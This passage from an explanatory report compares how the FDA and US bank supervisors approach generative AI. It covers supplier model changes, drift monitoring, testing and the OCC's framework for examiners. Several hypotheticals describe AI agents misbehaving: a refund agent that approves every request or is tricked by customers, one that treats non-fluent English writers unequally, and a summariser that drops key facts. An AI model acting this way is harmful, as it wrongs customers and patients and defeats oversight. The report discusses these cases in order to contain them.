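| Memory of earlier conversations | No, because it differs between users |
| The user's wording and the conversation so far | No |
| Random choices and rounding | No, unless the maker has removed both |

A chatbot with fixed parameters may still not behave like a locked algorithm. It might give a patient different advice in June than in March because someone updated the guideline it retrieves. To find out why, an auditor would need a log of the whole exchange, including the retrieved passages and any tool results, and not just the version number.

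### Dependence on a supplier

Many products use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on. The FDA has described such models as "intended to change rapidly over time". Suppliers commonly offer dated versions that developers can keep using until the supplier retires them. Using a dated version prevents planned upgrades from changing the product unexpectedly, but the developer still has to replace the model on the supplier's schedule.

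Suppose a supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a model. If review took the median 151 days, a device maker that needed a new 510(k) for the replacement could not get it in time, even if it applied on the day of the notice. It would have to suspend the product unless the FDA had already authorised the change in a plan. With a year's notice, the maker would have about seven months to choose a new model, test it and apply. A bank needs no such permission, so whether it can switch in time depends on how quickly its validators can test the replacement.

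Some changes in a model's answers come without notice. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a fault that sent some requests for one model to wrongly configured servers. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests in early August 2025 and 16% in the worst hour at the end of the month. Users got worse answers even though the model's name and version had not changed.

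A device maker or bank can look for such changes by repeating a fixed set of questions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, reports that the firm suggested nightly reruns to the agency in 2024. Unlike a conventional fraud model's scores, a language model's answers may vary even if the vendor has changed nothing, so the tester has to compare rates rather than individual answers.

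Suppose a model is tested every night on 400 questions and normally passes 95% of them, with results varying independently from night to night. An alarm set three standard deviations below that average would sound at just under 92%. If a supplier's change lowered the true pass rate to 91%, the alarm would have about a two-thirds chance of sounding each night, so the maker would probably find out within two days. A drop to 94% could go unnoticed for weeks.

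Once the original model is retired, it also can't serve as a baseline against bio-creep, because nobody can run it on new patients. The maker can keep its recorded answers to the old test questions, but those questions will become outdated and developers will become familiar with them.

A maker can avoid this problem by running a model with published parameters on its own computers, where it can keep the same version for as long as it likes. But it then has to maintain the system itself, and it may have to settle for a less capable model.

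### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026. It asked for comments by October 19 and stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

The FDA has little experience of authorising these products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a briefing for Congress, reports that the agency does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In March 2026, however, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's app for patients. The designation offers makers of promising devices closer contact with reviewers and priority review. MedTech Dive also reports that no regulated device on the market uses generative AI, but Innolitics describes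 UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language model. The sources may be using different definitions, since Innolitics explains that UpDoc's conversation is built around a fixed protocol.

The FDA would rank risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Independence has four levels. A program might provide information without directing anyone, such as a heart attack risk score, or strongly advise a patient to seek emergency care. It might act under a clinician's supervision or entirely on its own.

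The second scale separates equally independent programs by risk. A program that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. The FDA may also assign higher risk to functions for patients, who often cannot recognise a wrong answer, and to measurements that users cannot check. It is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice less directive. A conversation can become more directive as it goes on, so the agency is also considering how to assess realistic exchanges as well as single answers.

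This approach deals with variable output better than the locked/adaptive distinction because it starts from the harm a wrong answer could cause. It still leaves makers uncertain. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each level of risk would require or how the levels relate to its three device classes. The FDA also does not settle which generative functions are medical devices.

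**Testing before sale.** The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would test the finished device, because testing the foundation model alone would miss the effects of prompts, documents and filters. The first stage would be benchmarking on many test cases, without affecting patients. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and serving different groups of patients equally well. Tests in another area would use repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations to measure directly how much the device's answers vary even when the model has not been retrained. Needless refusals and unnecessary trips to the emergency department would also count as failures.

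The second stage would confirm that the device works in clinical practice. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's note, describes options ranging from tests on past patients' data to prospective studies. In a "shadow deployment", the device runs alongside normal care but clinicians do not act on its output. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician. A language model could do some of the grading if it were independent of the device maker and the foundation model's developer.

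In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for ordinary device testing. The harder question, in Lenz's view, is how a maker should set pass marks for a product with such varied outputs, and the FDA does not discuss this. The gap is serious because even thousands of test runs don't help much if nobody knows whether a 1% rate of dangerous answers is acceptable.

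The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. A maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which sells related services, strongly favours this trade because premarket studies are expensive and cover only one version at one point in time. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

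Monitoring would catch common faults but miss most rare ones. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000. It would make about 100 such mistakes a month, but clinicians who reviewed a random sample of 1,000 conversations each month would see one only about every ten months. Premarket tests can include hundreds of simulated emergencies, so they are better for finding rare but serious errors. Monitoring can then show whether real patients differ from the simulated ones.

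The FDA distinguishes a device maker's own updates from changes made by a foundation model's developer. Depending on the change, the maker might only have to document it or might need authorisation first. Predetermined change control plans could cover some changes. The agency also asks how makers should detect and evaluate suppliers' changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods.

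Device makers cannot easily cover a supplier's next model in a change plan, because they cannot describe a model they have not seen. They could still specify the tests that any replacement must pass. Whether reviewers would accept this depends on how literally they apply the requirement to list specific changes.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a foundation model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could cite in their applications. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's design, the origins of its training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. It would not authorise the model for any use, and device makers would still have to test their own products. Device makers might no longer have to ask suppliers for secrets they will not share. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers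 have limited incentive to disclose, and a supplier that earns little from medicine might not file one.

### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The most detailed support for the risk scales came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that represents device makers and foundation model suppliers, among others. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two scales "a meaningful conceptual advance" but asks the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber also warns that poorly judged rules could delay useful products or discourage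 investment.

Provider groups focused on who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is reasonable for faults in the model, which a doctor can't inspect. It is less convincing for faults in the documents a hospital chooses for the device to retrieve or the instructions the hospital writes for it. Responsibility for those faults should fall on whoever controls the part that failed, and the device maker can identify that party only if it keeps good logs.

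Some positions predate the paper. After an FDA committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The CTA, a trade association for technology companies, warned in a separate letter that rules for physical devices could force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" and hinder rapid safety updates. The AMA, which represents US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

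The day after comments closed, US and UK regulators at The MedTech Conference in Boston described continuing work on frameworks that would suit generative AI better, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Neither country has adopted one yet. Covington warns that formal US policy could be months or years away, since several years passed between the FDA's 2019 discussion paper and its main guidance on AI devices.

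### The gap in US bank guidance

US bank supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on model risk. Agentic AI can plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools, such as looking up an account and then sending a payment. A bank retraining a fraud model can use the guidance's advice on validation, monitoring and vendors, but it has no equivalent interagency guidance for a language model that handles customers' complaints. The agencies promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

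The boundary will be hard to apply to mixed systems. Suppose a language model reads applicants' bank statements and sorts their spending into categories, and a conventional credit model uses the totals. The guidance covers the credit model, but a change in the language model could raise or lower thousands of credit scores. A cautious bank would validate the two models together.

On November 4, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), its framework for examiners. The title is the administration's name for AI in general and does not imply that banks have machines more capable than people. The OCC notes that its model risk principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic models. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the document with help from AI and that a person reviewed and approved it.

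The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars:

| Pillar | Main concern | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Permitted uses |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Classification of each use |
| Control | How to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control, model risk, data, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
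| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and keeps operating | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Testing, records, vendor risk, internal audit |

The OCC treats model risk management as one control among several. Its examiners can add points specific to AI to their usual reviews, and uses with more serious consequences may call for more independent validation. The OCC treats vendors, along with testing and audit, as sources of evidence that controls still work. This approach suits a supplier's model well because a bank can ask for evidence that the bank's limits still hold after a change, even though it can't ensure that the model stays the same.

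Banks may rank each use by how serious its consequences could be, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework includes a sample method for sorting uses into tiers and the general idea that more serious consequences may justify tighter limits on autonomy.

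The OCC's framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of super intelligence sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks will probably study the framework anyway, because it lists subjects that an examiner may raise.

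### Whether limits can replace stable outputs

The FDA and the OCC measure risk in similar ways, by what a system can do and how serious a mistake would be. A company can manage that risk by keeping the system unchanged, using version numbers, dated models and repeatable output. It can also limit what the system may do, so that changes in its behaviour cause less harm. Device law still relies mainly on the first approach, since the FDA authorises a particular device before sale. The OCC's framework leans toward the second, starting with which actions a bank lets the system take.

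Limits can achieve a lot, as a medical example shows. Suppose a program phones people with type 2 diabetes every morning and asks for their fasting blood sugar. A language model holds the conversation and passes the readings to a fixed protocol that the patient's doctor has approved. Every third day the protocol raises the insulin dose by 2 units if the average is above 130 milligrams per decilitre, or lowers it by 4 units if any reading was below 70. It can never set a dose above 40 units.

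The language model's questions can now be worded differently every day without affecting treatment, and the supplier can replace the model without changing how the protocol turns readings into doses. But if a new version records a spoken "sixty-two" as "one sixty-two", the protocol may raise the dose when it should have lowered it. If the model made similar mistakes for a month, a patient who started on 20 units could reach the 40-unit limit while already having dangerously low blood sugar.

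Better limits would reduce this danger. The program could repeat each reading and wait for the patient to confirm it, and a nurse could check any total increase of more than 4 units. These measures would work with any language model.

Dose limits do not help, however, if a patient mentions feeling shaky and confused and the program carries on with its questions. These can be signs of low blood sugar that needs urgent treatment. The maker therefore still has to test how reliably the program recognises emergencies. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them would take about 300 varied test conversations without a miss. The maker would have to repeat the test whenever it or the supplier changed the model, though using simulated patients would be much quicker than collecting records of real ones.

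Financial losses are easier to limit. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent refund card fees of up to $50, only to the account that paid the fee, and no more than once per customer every three months. Ordinary software enforces these rules and stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $20,000. Even if a supplier's update makes the agent approve every request, or customers learn how to trick it, the bank cannot lose more than $20,000 a day through these refunds. To cap these losses, the bank doesn't need the agent to give the same answer every time.

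An update to a bank's agent might harm some customers even if the agent stays within its limits. Suppose the agent used to grant 80% of justified requests from every group of customers. After an update, it still grants 80% of those from people who write fluent English, but only 60% of those from everyone else. The bank would be paying out less than before, and it would discover the problem only by sending the agent requests that are identical except for their style of English, or by comparing the agent's decisions across groups.

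Even a system with no power to act can affect decisions. A language model that summarises loan applications for a credit officer might count as internal drafting assistance, the lower-risk use in the OCC's example. If a new version stops mentioning that an applicant missed payments because of a hospital stay, the officer may refuse the loan. An examiner could treat this use as high risk because the OCC emphasises consequences, but the danger is harder to overlook under the FDA's approach, which has a separate category for information that directs action. Because the lender must give accurate reasons for the refusal, it would also have to keep the summary the officer saw.

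Limits on permitted actions can therefore replace stable outputs when the main harm comes from an action that software can count, cap or block. They are a poor substitute when harm comes from words, failure to act or unequal treatment. The maker of the insulin program could ask the FDA to authorise the dosing protocol and its limits, with a change plan that allows new language models if they pass tests on reading numbers and recognising emergencies. The bank could adopt a similar rule for its refund agent without seeking approval. A chatbot that gives open-ended medical advice would be much harder to handle this way, because no short list of permitted actions covers everything it might tell a patient.
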